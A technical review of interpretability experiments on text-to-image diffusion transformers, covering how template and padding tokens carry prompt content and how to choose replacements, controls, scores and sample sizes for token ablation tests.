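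A follow-up experiment in the paper's appendix supports this objection. Li and colleagues copied the query, key and value vectors for only one group of text tokens, instead of whole heads, over more and more layers. Copying the template tokens' vectors changed the image drastically after only a fraction of the layers, while copying the prompt tokens' vectors changed almost nothing until nearly all layers were included. Neither produced a banana, and Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's identity.

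The prompt-reading heads have some effect, since copying them in the first transplant removed the apple. A mixture of apple and banana signals that cancel each other could explain why the image lost the apple without gaining a banana.

The roughly 270 heads that drive the change are concentrated in the early and late layers, with 89 in the first ten, 85 in the last ten and only 96 in the forty between them. Copying only the early group turned an apple into a banana and vice versa. Copying the middle group changed almost nothing, and copying the late group distorted the image. This suggests that the early layers determine the object's identity, at least within this single step.

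### Blocking attention to the prompt or the image

In the fourth test, Li and colleagues examined where the template tokens get their content. They blocked the template tokens' attention to either the prompt tokens or the image tokens, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. Blocking attention to the prompt left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image in the first layer alone had little effect, but blocking it in the first two layers made the apple disappear.

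In the first layer, the image tokens are still pure noise and have nothing to pass on. Li and colleagues infer that the prompt's content enters the image in the first layer and the template tokens in the second. The full route would then have three links:

| Proposed link | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to image, in the first layer | Blocking the template tokens' attention to the image does little in the first layer but a lot once it includes the second | The timing is indirect evidence, since the test doesn't block the image's attention to the prompt |
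| Image to template tokens, in the second layer | The apple survives when the template tokens can't attend to the prompt, but not when they can't attend to the image | Blocking the image may damage the template tokens |
| Template tokens to image, in later layers | The template tokens receive a lot of attention, and replacing their vectors disrupts the picture | Replacing them never transfers the banana |

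Blocking the image removes far more tokens from attention than blocking the prompt. "An apple" has two prompt tokens, while a 1024 × 1024 image usually has 4,096 image tokens. With the image blocked, each template token must divide all its attention among seven text tokens. If it normally gave 90% of its attention to the image, every remaining weight would become ten times as large. The resulting vectors could be unlike any that occurred in training. Because later image layers attend strongly to these vectors, they could ruin the picture even if they don't normally store the apple.

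The timing is also puzzling. When the block covers two layers, the template tokens can attend to the image again from the third layer on, with 58 layers left, so they should be able to recover the apple if the image already contained it. Lasting damage to their vectors seems at least as likely an explanation as the image needing their content immediately, because in Qwen-Image's ordinary runs these tokens receive almost no attention in the first layer, and that attention reaches half its later level only at layer 11.

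A better test would let the template tokens attend to image vectors from the banana run. If these tokens pass on the object's identity, the picture should look more like a banana, whereas damage alone should produce neither fruit.

The transplant and the blocking test also both use a single step that starts from noise. In an ordinary run, the image tokens already contain a rough object after the first few steps, so text tokens can receive information about it starting in the first layer. The route may therefore differ for most of the run. A prompt with one object and no attributes also can't show whether five template tokens could store information about several objects, their colours and their positions.

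### Removing heads as a check

Li and colleagues also removed heads during the last 80% of denoising steps in an ordinary run of Qwen-Image-2512. This avoids the single-step problem, but the removal begins after the stage when, they say, the model determines the object's identity. HPSv3, in the last column, is a newer version of the preference score HPS-v2.

| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
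| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 288 with the most attention to prompt tokens | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 with the most attention to template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 at random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Heads that attend strongly to the template tokens matter more than those that attend strongly to the prompt, as expected if the proposed route is correct. But removing them causes a drop of 6.5 points, while removing random heads causes a drop of almost 25. If the template tokens mainly stored the object's identity, one might expect the heads that read from them to be among the most important.

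Removing random heads is a harsh comparison because many of them connect image positions with each other. Li and colleagues found that removing even a small fraction of these image-to-image heads breaks the picture into incoherent patches. The large loss from random removal is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the object. It does show that a head's heavy attention to template tokens doesn't indicate that the head is indispensable.

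Removing the 360 prompt-reading heads in the top row cut computation in the joint-attention layers by 20% and lowered GenEval by only 1.4 points, though the picture still changed considerably (LPIPS 0.39). These heads matter little late in the run, which is consistent with experiments by Yi and colleagues, who removed all text from the later steps of Stable Diffusion with little loss. The heads could still be important in the first steps.

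### Other models and tasks

The attention pattern also appears in models other than Qwen-Image. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on FLUX.2, whose text encoder is a Mistral model, and on Krea-2-Turbo, which uses a smaller Qwen model. On GenEval prompts, template tokens received 92% of the attention to text in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. The share in the two-step version of Qwen-Image was 77%, nearly the same as in the original.

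FLUX.2 keeps its whole chat format, including a system message before the prompt. The word "that" in this message was the most-attended text token in a third of the measurements. Its vector is the same for every prompt when it leaves the encoder, because Mistral's language model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Any prompt content found in the vector later must have entered it inside the diffusion model, so this token would be a good target for a replacement test.

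In Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which edits a picture according to an instruction, each template token received 13.8 times as much attention as an instruction token and 7.7 times as much as a text-encoder token that describes the original picture.

These measurements show that the attention pattern is widespread, but not that template tokens store content in all these models. Li and colleagues repeated the head transplant on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo and report results consistent with those for Qwen-Image. The transplant has the same weakness in these models, because it also copies vectors at the image positions.

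### Copying what the image writes into the text

Stronger evidence that content passes from image to text comes from a different transplant. In joint attention, the output at the text positions is the sum of two parts:

O_text = A_text→text V_text + A_image→text V_image

Here the arrows show the direction in which content flows. The second part is everything the text tokens take in from the image in that layer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Images Talk Back*, call it the image-to-text message. (Li and colleagues use "image-to-text" for the opposite direction, in which image positions attend to text.)

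Yang and colleagues collected 400 pairs of runs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. Both runs in a pair had the same prompt but different seeds, and only one had produced a correct image. The researchers then copied the message from one run into the other:

message = (1 − λ) × recipient's message + λ × donor's message

With λ = 1, the donor's message completely replaces the recipient's, but the recipient keeps its own prompt and starting noise. Messages from successful runs fixed some failed images, and messages from failed runs made some successful images fail. Random messages of the same size rarely changed the outcome.

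This control makes the experiment more convincing than blocking. A random message also disturbs the text vectors, so disturbance alone can't explain the repairs. The message must contain information about the objects or attributes in the donor's image, and later layers must use it. In complete runs of 40 steps, copying messages in only the first eight steps produced about two-thirds of the repairs, while late copying rarely changed the result.

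When Yang and colleagues weakened the influence of the message, the images matched their prompts better, which casts doubt on the idea that a model needs this route to preserve the object. The message can preserve mistakes as well as correct content. If the prompt asks for an apple and an orange but the developing image contains only an apple, the text tokens may pick up information about a scene without an orange and pass it back to the image.

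In the simplest version of their method, the researchers scaled down the image's influence on the text and scaled up the text's influence on the image. Together, these changes raised the GenEval score from 0.666 to 0.687 in FLUX and from 0.689 to 0.705 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers also tested each change separately on FLUX, in a version that steers away from a second prediction during the first 20% of the steps and uses no ordinary guidance. Countering the image's influence on the text raised the score from 0.360 to 0.628, while strengthening the text's influence on the image raised it from 0.360 to 0.447.

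This doesn't directly contradict the blocking result in Qwen-Image. Yang and colleagues changed the strength of the message for all text tokens, while Li and colleagues removed it for the template tokens, and they used different models. Yang and colleagues also scaled the message after the softmax, so the other attention weights in the layer didn't change. Repeating the Qwen-Image test this way would reduce the risk of damaging the template tokens.

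### Changing the text in one block at a time

Another way to find out where text matters is to change all the text vectors at a single layer, or block. In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image on 633 prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations, with five seeds each. Working on one block at a time, they removed the block, set its text vectors to zero, or doubled them. A vision-language model judged whether the images matched the prompts.

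Setting the text to zero did the most damage in the first 20 or so blocks, and it usually did more damage than removing the whole block. In later blocks, it mainly affected details. Qwen-Image was less sensitive, with losses mostly in its first and last few blocks.

The Qwen-Image result matters for the proposed route because the zeroed vectors include the template tokens. If the template tokens alone carried the object through the middle of the network, zeroing them there should remove it. The picture survived, which suggests that the image tokens also hold the object and may pass it back to the text tokens in the next block. This assumes that the zeros stay in the text stream after the block, as they usually would when a block's input is changed. If the original text vectors returned afterwards, the test would show only that the model can do without the text in one block.

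Doubling the text vectors improved the match with the prompt in some blocks. The researchers turned this into a method that multiplies the text by 1.5 in four or five evenly spaced blocks. GenEval rose from 0.664 to 0.716 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 0.654 to 0.683 in FLUX.1-dev. Part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right blocks, as these scores from T2I-CompBench, another test of prompt matching, show for FLUX.1-dev:

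| Text vectors strengthened in | Colour | Shape | Position in the image plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| Five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| Five selected blocks | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| All blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |

Randomly chosen blocks give 29% to 63% of the gain from the selected blocks, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that the selected blocks have a special role.

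It is also unclear what multiplying the text vectors does. Blocks of this type normalize the vectors before attention, which cancels a change in their length, but the next updates are still smaller relative to the enlarged vectors. Multiplication may therefore help mainly by preserving what the vectors already contained, including prompt content that the image's message would otherwise dilute. That would agree with the benefit Yang and colleagues got from weakening the message.

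*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) provides related evidence that text vectors lose some of their original structure as they pass through the network. It measures how much structure survives by the share of each text token's nearest neighbours at the input that are still its nearest neighbours in later layers. The method restores text features from early layers in later ones. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, this raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.666 to 0.698.

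Layers also differ in how much they matter for moving content in the opposite direction, from text to image. Using 50 prompts, *Seg4Diff* (2025) blurred the attention from image positions to text tokens in selected layers of a joint-attention model. Blurring some layers caused clear mismatches between prompt and image, while blurring others changed little. The layers with clear effects were those where attention from image regions to words best matched the objects, notably the ninth block. Averaging over all layers, as in the template-token measurements, can hide such differences.

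### How spatial relations reach the image

A token's content can also end up in another token before the diffusion model begins. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) studied this in small models trained from scratch to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The models used cross-attention, so the text vectors stayed fixed during denoising.

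In one model, each word had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the prompt. No word's vector contained information about any other word, so the diffusion model had to combine them itself. Wang and colleagues searched the attention maps for heads that linked an object in the image to a relation word or a shape word, and then tested the candidates by removing their contribution from those words:

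| Head | What it takes from the prompt | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 8 | The relation, such as "above" | Correct relations fall from 67% to 33% |
| Layer 4, head 3 | The shape, such as "square" | Correct shapes fall from 90% to 76% |

Both heads were needed, while removing other heads had little effect. The first head marks the part of the image where the first object should go, and the second uses that mark to place the right shape. To test how content passes between them, Wang and colleagues added the first head's output to otherwise blank image positions. The second head then attended to "square" from the marked positions, which it didn't do without the mark.

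In a model with T5 as its text encoder, by contrast, blocking attention to the relation word had little effect, while blocking the second shape word lowered the scores for shape and relation by 50%. T5 had evidently copied the relation into the vector for the second shape. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by changing only that vector. They subtracted their estimate of the part that stood for "lower left" and added a stronger version of the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly but kept their shapes and colours.

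This is direct evidence of where the relation was stored, because the change produced a specific new arrangement rather than just an error. It also shows why removing a word's own vector can be misleading. Yu and Lu found that removing relation words ruined the physical relations in their images, but the same kind of test on the T5 model here would make the relation word seem almost irrelevant.

The T5 model was also fragile. The table shows the share of correct relations when the prompt had the same form as in training and when Wang and colleagues added "the" before the second object:

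| Text encoder | Same form as in training | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position codes | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

In the T5 model, the extra word shifted the second shape's vector in a direction that the diffusion model treated as a different relation. CLIP also stored the relation mainly in the second shape word, yet the diffusion model that used CLIP was robust. Storing two kinds of content in one vector therefore doesn't always make a model fragile.

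These results come from models trained on only three shapes and eight relations. PixArt-Σ, an existing model with the same general design, produced usable results for only eight of 30 pairs of objects. For the prompt it followed most accurately, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, but the nouns also carried some of the spatial information.

### Why dispensable sinks can still hold content

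The Qwen-Image results can be consistent with the seemingly conflicting results for Stable Diffusion 3, where blocking the most-attended tokens barely changed the average match with the prompt. This is because a token can store an object's identity even when the model also stores it elsewhere. Such a token could have a large keep-only effect and no removal effect, as defined in the first section.

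The experiments also removed very different things. Wu and Summa blocked the sinks in at most three layers. In their blocking test, Li and colleagues changed how the template tokens formed, and any damage could affect every later layer. In Qwen-Image, they removed a fifth of the network's heads, which is also far more than one token in one layer.

The tokens also don't have to be the same kind in both models. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and its attention sinks might hold no content, while the template tokens in Qwen-Image might hold information about an object. Different training could easily lead one model to store information in its most-attended tokens and another to use them mainly to absorb spare attention.

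The measures of success also differ. The main result for Stable Diffusion 3 is a CLIP score averaged over hundreds of prompts, while the blocking test in Qwen-Image checked whether one apple still appeared in the image.

The findings would conflict only if the same intervention on comparable tokens gave opposite results. Researchers could test this by blocking the image's attention to Qwen-Image's template tokens in one layer at a time, with ordinary sampling and hundreds of prompts. If the objects still appeared, the template tokens, even if they hold the object's identity, would be as dispensable in a single layer as the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3.

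## Choosing replacements, controls and outcome measures

Anyone running a token test has to choose a vector to replace the token, other runs to compare the result with, and a measure of the difference. These choices can affect the result as much as the tokens do. In the FLUX padding test, for instance, the padding's estimated share of the prompt's effect ranges from 0% to 52% for the same four sets of images, depending on the score and the kind of test. Much of the advice on these choices comes from research on language models, and most of it applies to diffusion models too.

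### Deleting content without adding any

Replacing a vector removes the information it held, but the new vector can also have effects of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects spoofing. The new vector may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the input and put the model in a state that never occurred in training. If replacing the vector for "pelican" with zeros produces a blurred image with no recognizable subject, the cause could be the loss of information about the pelican or the model's inability to process the zeros normally.

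Li and Janson separate the two effects by comparing replacements. Any vector that doesn't depend on the input deletes all the information about it, so if one such vector does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's ordinary output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the constant a in place, and L measures the difference between them.

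They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. The table compares the damage from the best constant with the damage from other replacements, for the median component:

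| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% |
| Value from another sentence | 17.7% |
| Average over sentences | 33.0% |
| Value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% |

Zeros did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, so most of a typical component's apparent importance in a zero test came from the zeros. The best constant can instead make a component look less important than it is, because the search uses sentences from a single task and the constant may supply content that all of them need. The percentages describe parts of a small language model and won't carry over to text tokens in an image model, but the choice of replacement can distort measured importance there too.

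### Four common replacements

Replacing a token's vector with zeros tests what happens when that position supplies an empty vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, and repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros as a check.

A token whose vector is set to zero still receives cross-attention, so zero isn't a neutral replacement. If the key projection has no bias term, the token's key is also zero, and its score is 0 at every image position. The softmax turns that score into e⁰ = 1 before normalizing. If the words have scores of −2, each zeroed token gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as a word. Setting 70 padding vectors to zero can therefore reduce the attention on the words as well as remove the information in the padding.

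Replacing a token's vector with an average over a set of prompts tests what the token adds beyond what is typical for that set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes only the information that varies across the set. If an experimenter replaces "pelican" with an average over animal names, the new vector still holds whatever those names have in common, and the picture may well show some animal. An average over many kinds of nouns would also remove the information that animal names share.

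Averages can also be unlike any real token vector, partly because averaging can shorten vectors. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71, and the average of four has length 0.5. This isn't always a serious problem, since Spingarn and colleagues got good images using averaged word vectors in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

Clean pads test what a token adds beyond filler. Each one is a vector that the encoder produces, but its position can be unusual because padding normally follows the prompt, and a keep-only test of "lic" puts pads on both sides of that token.

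The encoded empty prompt is a close alternative that keeps the start and end markers in their usual positions. Developers also train many image models on it, replacing some captions with the empty prompt so that the model learns the text-free prediction used in classifier-free guidance.

Replacing a token's vectors with vectors from another prompt tests the effect of what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Similarly, replacing "pelican" with "heron" tests which tokens make the bird a pelican. It can't show which tokens make it a bird, because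 both prompts specify a bird. The two words should also occupy the same token positions. T5 splits "pelican" into three tokens, so finding a matching word takes some searching.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested two ways to corrupt a word, swapping it for another word and adding random noise to its vector. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which certain heads of GPT-2 small find the right name and copy it. In ordinary sentences, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. Swapping one name for the other left the heads working as usual, with the roles reversed. Adding noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

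The choice between noise and swapping also changed which parts of a model looked important. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, though they say they have only tentative evidence that noise takes the model outside its normal range.

For an image model, clean pads or the empty prompt are better for testing whether a token matters at all, while a swap is better for finding which token determines whether the image shows a pelican or a heron. Repeating the test with a second replacement, as Yi and colleagues did with zeros and random vectors, takes little extra work and helps check whether the result depends on the replacement used.

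### Normal vectors in abnormal combinations

Even if every vector in a spliced sequence is normal, the sequence as a whole may not be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes, in which the coordinates vary independently.

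The vectors of a prompt don't vary independently. In CLIP, the end-of-text vector normally reflects the words before it. A splice can combine the vector for "pelican" with an end-of-text vector that contains no information about pelicans, which no prompt would produce.

Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods moved activations outside their normal distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then confirm the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason. They demonstrated this in artificial examples, so their work doesn't show how often it happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute between other researchers about how common one form of the problem is.

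One practical check is to measure how far a replaced vector lies from the normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of language models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of vectors from ordinary runs. By default, the library flags vectors with D above 2. That threshold would be far too low for whole token vectors, because an ordinary vector with d independent, normally distributed components has a distance of about √d. For the 4,096 components of a T5 vector in FLUX, that is 64. It is better to measure the distances of ordinary vectors that did not go into μ and Σ, and to flag replacements that lie further out than nearly all of them. For a spliced prompt, the check has to cover combinations of positions, since each vector may pass by itself.

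### Controls and the errors they catch

Using the same prompt and seed for both runs keeps the starting noise out of the comparison, and it also makes the test more precise. If scores in both runs have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference between two paired scores has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

If paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, a paired test needs only a tenth as many prompts as an unpaired one for the same precision. However, pairing doesn't keep the rest of the picture in place, because a small change early in denoising can lead to a different layout.

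Running the new code without replacing anything, as Wu and Summa did when they got pixel-identical images, catches programming errors but doesn't test the code that makes the replacement. Replacing each vector with the one from the same position in a second run of the same prompt tests that code too. The picture should stay the same, and if it changes, the code may be copying from the wrong position or layer. On hardware that doesn't give exactly repeatable results, the images should differ no more than those from two ordinary runs.

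Images generated from clean pads alone set the floor for a similarity score. In the FLUX test, images from the contextual pads have a similarity of 0.72 to the originals, but images from clean pads already reach 0.46, so only the difference of 0.26 can come from the prompt. The clean-pad run has to use the same procedure as the other runs, including the same treatment of the pooled vector.

A control that replaces the same number of random tokens of the same kind shows how much of the effect would come from replacing any tokens at all. It helps to choose control tokens in similar positions and to average over several random draws. One replacement may still change a token's vector far more than another, so one can measure how much each replacement changes the model's first denoising prediction and choose control tokens with a similar value.

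Replacing a vector in stages catches effects that appear only at an extreme setting. For a token vector h and a clean pad c, the blend is

h(λ) = (1 − λ)h + λc

with λ running from 0 to 1. A score that falls steadily is easier to trust than one that stays level until λ = 1 and then collapses. A sudden change isn't proof of an artefact, though, because an object may simply need a certain amount of content before it appears. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) offers some reassurance about full removal. Halving the activations of a model's components ranked the components much as setting them to zero did.

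Weak replacements also isolate the token's own contribution better, because they keep the old and new activations close together. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that estimates from activation patching include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the old and new activations. However, a weak replacement may change the image too little to measure.

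The last control is a margin, fixed before the experiment, below which a change is too small to matter. An effect can be called negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies within this margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because that is the result of almost every small, noisy study.

The result for one suppressed token meets this standard with Wu and Summa's margin of 0.002 for the CLIP score. With five tokens suppressed, the interval excludes zero and just reaches the margin, so there is probably a very small effect.

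They based the margin on the noise they observed with 553 prompts, so a noisier experiment would get a wider margin. A better basis would be the smallest change that viewers notice, or a fixed fraction of the distance between the full score and the floor.

Their test of suppression in stages used a looser rule. They called a curve flat if every interval included zero and every average change was below 0.002. With 32 prompts, all five intervals for the CLIP score included zero, but all five also extended beyond the 0.002 margin, one of them to +0.0041. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the size of the margin. Using fewer prompts widens the intervals, which makes them more likely to include zero.

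### What the scores miss

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | An image and a text | Wrong numbers, swapped colours or positions, and details that the text doesn't mention |
| KID | Two collections of images | Whether each image fits its own prompt |
| LPIPS | Two images | Whether something disappeared, appeared or moved |
| Vision-language judge | An image and a question | Everything that the question doesn't ask about |

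KID compares collections of images, so it can miss changes in which image each prompt produces. If an intervention only shuffled the images among the prompts, the two collections would contain the same images and KID would show no difference. LPIPS has trouble with small objects, because a slight colour change across the whole picture can affect the score more than the loss of a distant pelican.

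A change in CLIP score needs to be read against the range of scores in the test. In the FLUX test, scores run from 0.10 for clean pads to 0.33 for the full prompt, so a drop of 0.01 is about 4% of the usable range. *Padding Tone* says that the CLIP score and KID may miss some nuances of image quality, and Wu and Summa say that finding subtle errors of composition may require object detectors or human raters. In their own tests, blocking many sinks lowered the preference score but didn't clearly lower the CLIP score, which shows why a second measure helps.

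A score can also miss an effect because it is already close to its minimum or maximum. Zhang and Nanda found an example with an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the right answer less likely. They started from a corrupted sentence, for which the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, and restored the head's original activation. The probability couldn't fall by more than 0.03, and it fell by 0.022, which wasn't enough to distinguish this head from the others. The head did stand out when they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, because that difference can be negative.

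The word "without" could cause the same problem in an image model. It should make glasses less likely, but a keep-only test can't show this if the images from clean pads never contain glasses. A removal test can detect either an increase or a decrease if the prompt sometimes produces glasses.

For swaps, a similar difference between two scores works well:

Y = CLIP(image, "a pelican") − CLIP(image, "a heron")

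A change that makes the whole picture clearer may raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared increase. Unlike a single score, the difference also shows whether the picture moved from one bird towards the other.

Vision-language judges can answer specific questions, but their accuracy depends on the question. Kaplan and colleagues had three people check 100 cases, half from the tests of single tokens and half from the tests of transfer between words:

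| Test | Judge's accuracy | Judge's F1 score | Agreement between people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the token produce the item? | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| Does content pass between words? | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.764 |

The F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases that the judge finds. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The judge did worse on transfer, where people also agreed less often. With 50 cases in each half, an accuracy of 0.810 is compatible with a true value between about 0.68 and 0.90, and 0.927 with one between about 0.82 and 0.97.

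Accuracy alone isn't enough to correct a result, because false alarms and misses have different effects. If a procedure detects a share s of real transfers and raises a false alarm in a share f of the other pairs, then

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Kaplan and colleagues observed transfer in 10.65% of pairs. If the judge detected 80% of real transfers and wrongly reported transfer in 5% of the other pairs, the true share would be 7.5%. If it wrongly reported transfer in 10% of the other pairs, the true share would be only 0.9%. Measuring a rare effect therefore requires a judge with very few false alarms, and a check against human answers should report both how often the judge misses real transfers and how often it reports false ones.

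The wording of the question also affects the result. Kaplan and colleagues describe their questions as yes-or-no, but the instructions reserved "Yes" for sets in which every image matched and allowed "Maybe" when only some did. If each image independently has a 90% chance of showing a pelican, all five images in a set will show one only 59% of the time. At 80%, the figure drops to 33%. Requiring every image to match can therefore make a fairly reliable token look like a failure, while accepting anything related to the description can overstate a token's effect.

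### Dividing the effect between pads and prompt tokens

How much of FLUX's picture depends on the padding? The in-process replacement test described earlier supplies the four scores needed for an answer. Two versions of *Padding Tone* give slightly different averages, and this calculation uses the following set:

| Kept from the prompt | Similarity to the original image | Similarity to the prompt text |
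|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens and pads | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Contextual pads only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Nothing (clean pads only) | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The total effect on image similarity is 1.00 − 0.46 = 0.54. Removing the pads lowers similarity from 1.00 to 0.91, a drop of 0.09, or 17% of the total. Keeping only the pads raises it from 0.46 to 0.72, a gain of 0.26, or 48%.

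Both answers are correct, but they assume different orders. The removal test measures what the pads add when the prompt tokens are already there, and the keep-only test measures what they add when nothing else is. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages over all possible orders. With two groups there are only two:

pads' share = ½(17% + 48%) ≈ 32%

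The same calculation gives the prompt tokens 68%, so the shares add up to the whole. Here are the results for both scores:

| Test | Pads, image similarity | Prompt tokens, image similarity | Pads, text similarity | Prompt tokens, text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 17% | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Keep-only | 48% | 83% | 52% | 100% |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32% | 68% | 26% | 74% |

Judged by text similarity, removing the pads costs nothing, yet the pads alone provide 52% of the effect. As with the redundant tokens in the first section, the pads hold content that the prompt tokens hold as well. The overlap can be calculated directly:

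overlap = (prompt tokens only) + (pads only) − (both) − (neither)

The overlap is 0.91 + 0.72 − 1.00 − 0.46 = 0.17 for image similarity and 0.12 for text similarity. Dividing by the total effects gives 31% and 52%, which equal the gaps between the keep-only and removal results. Part of the overlap may come from the score itself, if it rises more slowly as images become more alike.

Removal tests can also understate a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which do little in an ordinary run but take over when another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a removal test would have shown only about 30% of the original head's contribution.

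The image similarities need one more correction, because the full run scores exactly 1.00 only when compared with itself. Any altered run will score lower, even if the alteration removes nothing useful, because small disturbances change the details of a picture. Part of the 0.09 may therefore be unrelated to what the pads contained.

To correct for this, one can disturb the run by a similar amount without removing content and use the resulting similarity in place of 1.00. If that similarity is 0.97, the total effect shrinks to 0.51 and the pads' share by removal falls from 17% to 12%. If it is 0.91, the share by removal is zero. The Shapley value falls much less, to 31% in the first case and 29% in the second, because half of it comes from the keep-only test.

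These shares are rough. Figures from the other version of the paper, given in the section on in-process replacement, would put the pads' share at 37% by image similarity and 29% by text similarity. The 0% in the table also depends on rounding, since two scores that both round to 0.33 could differ by almost 0.01. The shares also don't show where the pads got their content.

The method also works with more groups. Treating the words, the end-of-text token and the pads of a CLIP model as three groups requires eight runs, and the Shapley value averages over six orders. Ten separate tokens require 1,024 runs per prompt and seed, so an experimenter would normally sample some of the orders at random.

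### How many prompts a test needs

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. To get from a half-width w₁ with n₁ prompts to a half-width w₂, one needs

n₂ = n₁(w₁ / w₂)²

Wu and Summa's interval for a single suppressed token was ±0.0012 with 553 prompts. Reducing it to ±0.0005 would take 553 × (0.0012 / 0.0005)² ≈ 3,200 prompts. GenEval doesn't have that many, so the experimenter would need another set of prompts.

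The same interval shows how large an effect the test could detect. Wu and Summa write that 553 prompts give more than 99% power to detect changes above 0.001. But an interval of ±0.0012 implies a standard error of about 0.0006, which gives only about 37% power to detect a change of 0.001. Even the narrowest of their three main intervals gives about 64%. Based on the ±0.0012 interval, 80% power would require roughly 1,600 prompts and 99% power roughly 3,800. The low power doesn't undermine their main result, because the interval still fits within the margin of 0.002, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.001.

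More seeds are only a partial substitute for more prompts. If the effect varies between prompts with variance σₚ² and between seeds with variance σₛ², the average over n prompts with m seeds each has variance

σₚ²/n + σₛ²/(nm)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, going from one seed to ten narrows the interval by 26%, while using ten times as many prompts narrows it by 68% for the same number of images. Treating 500 prompts with ten seeds each as 5,000 independent cases usually gives an interval that is too narrow. One can avoid this by averaging over each prompt's seeds and calculating the interval from the 500 averages.

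### What to report

A published token test should state:

- the model version, sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and seeds;
- the exact positions replaced, and the group to which the start, end-of-text and template tokens belong;
- the replacement vectors and their source, including the reference set for an average, and the treatment of the pooled vector;
- the blocks and steps at which the replacement happens, and whether the kept vectors evolve or come from another run;
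- the scores for the full run, the removal run, the keep-only run and the clean-pad floor;
- the result of the unaltered-code run and the rule for choosing random control tokens;
- the version and scale of every score, plus the exact question put to a judge and its rates of false alarms and misses;
- the number of prompts, the confidence interval across prompts, and the margin with the reason for choosing it.
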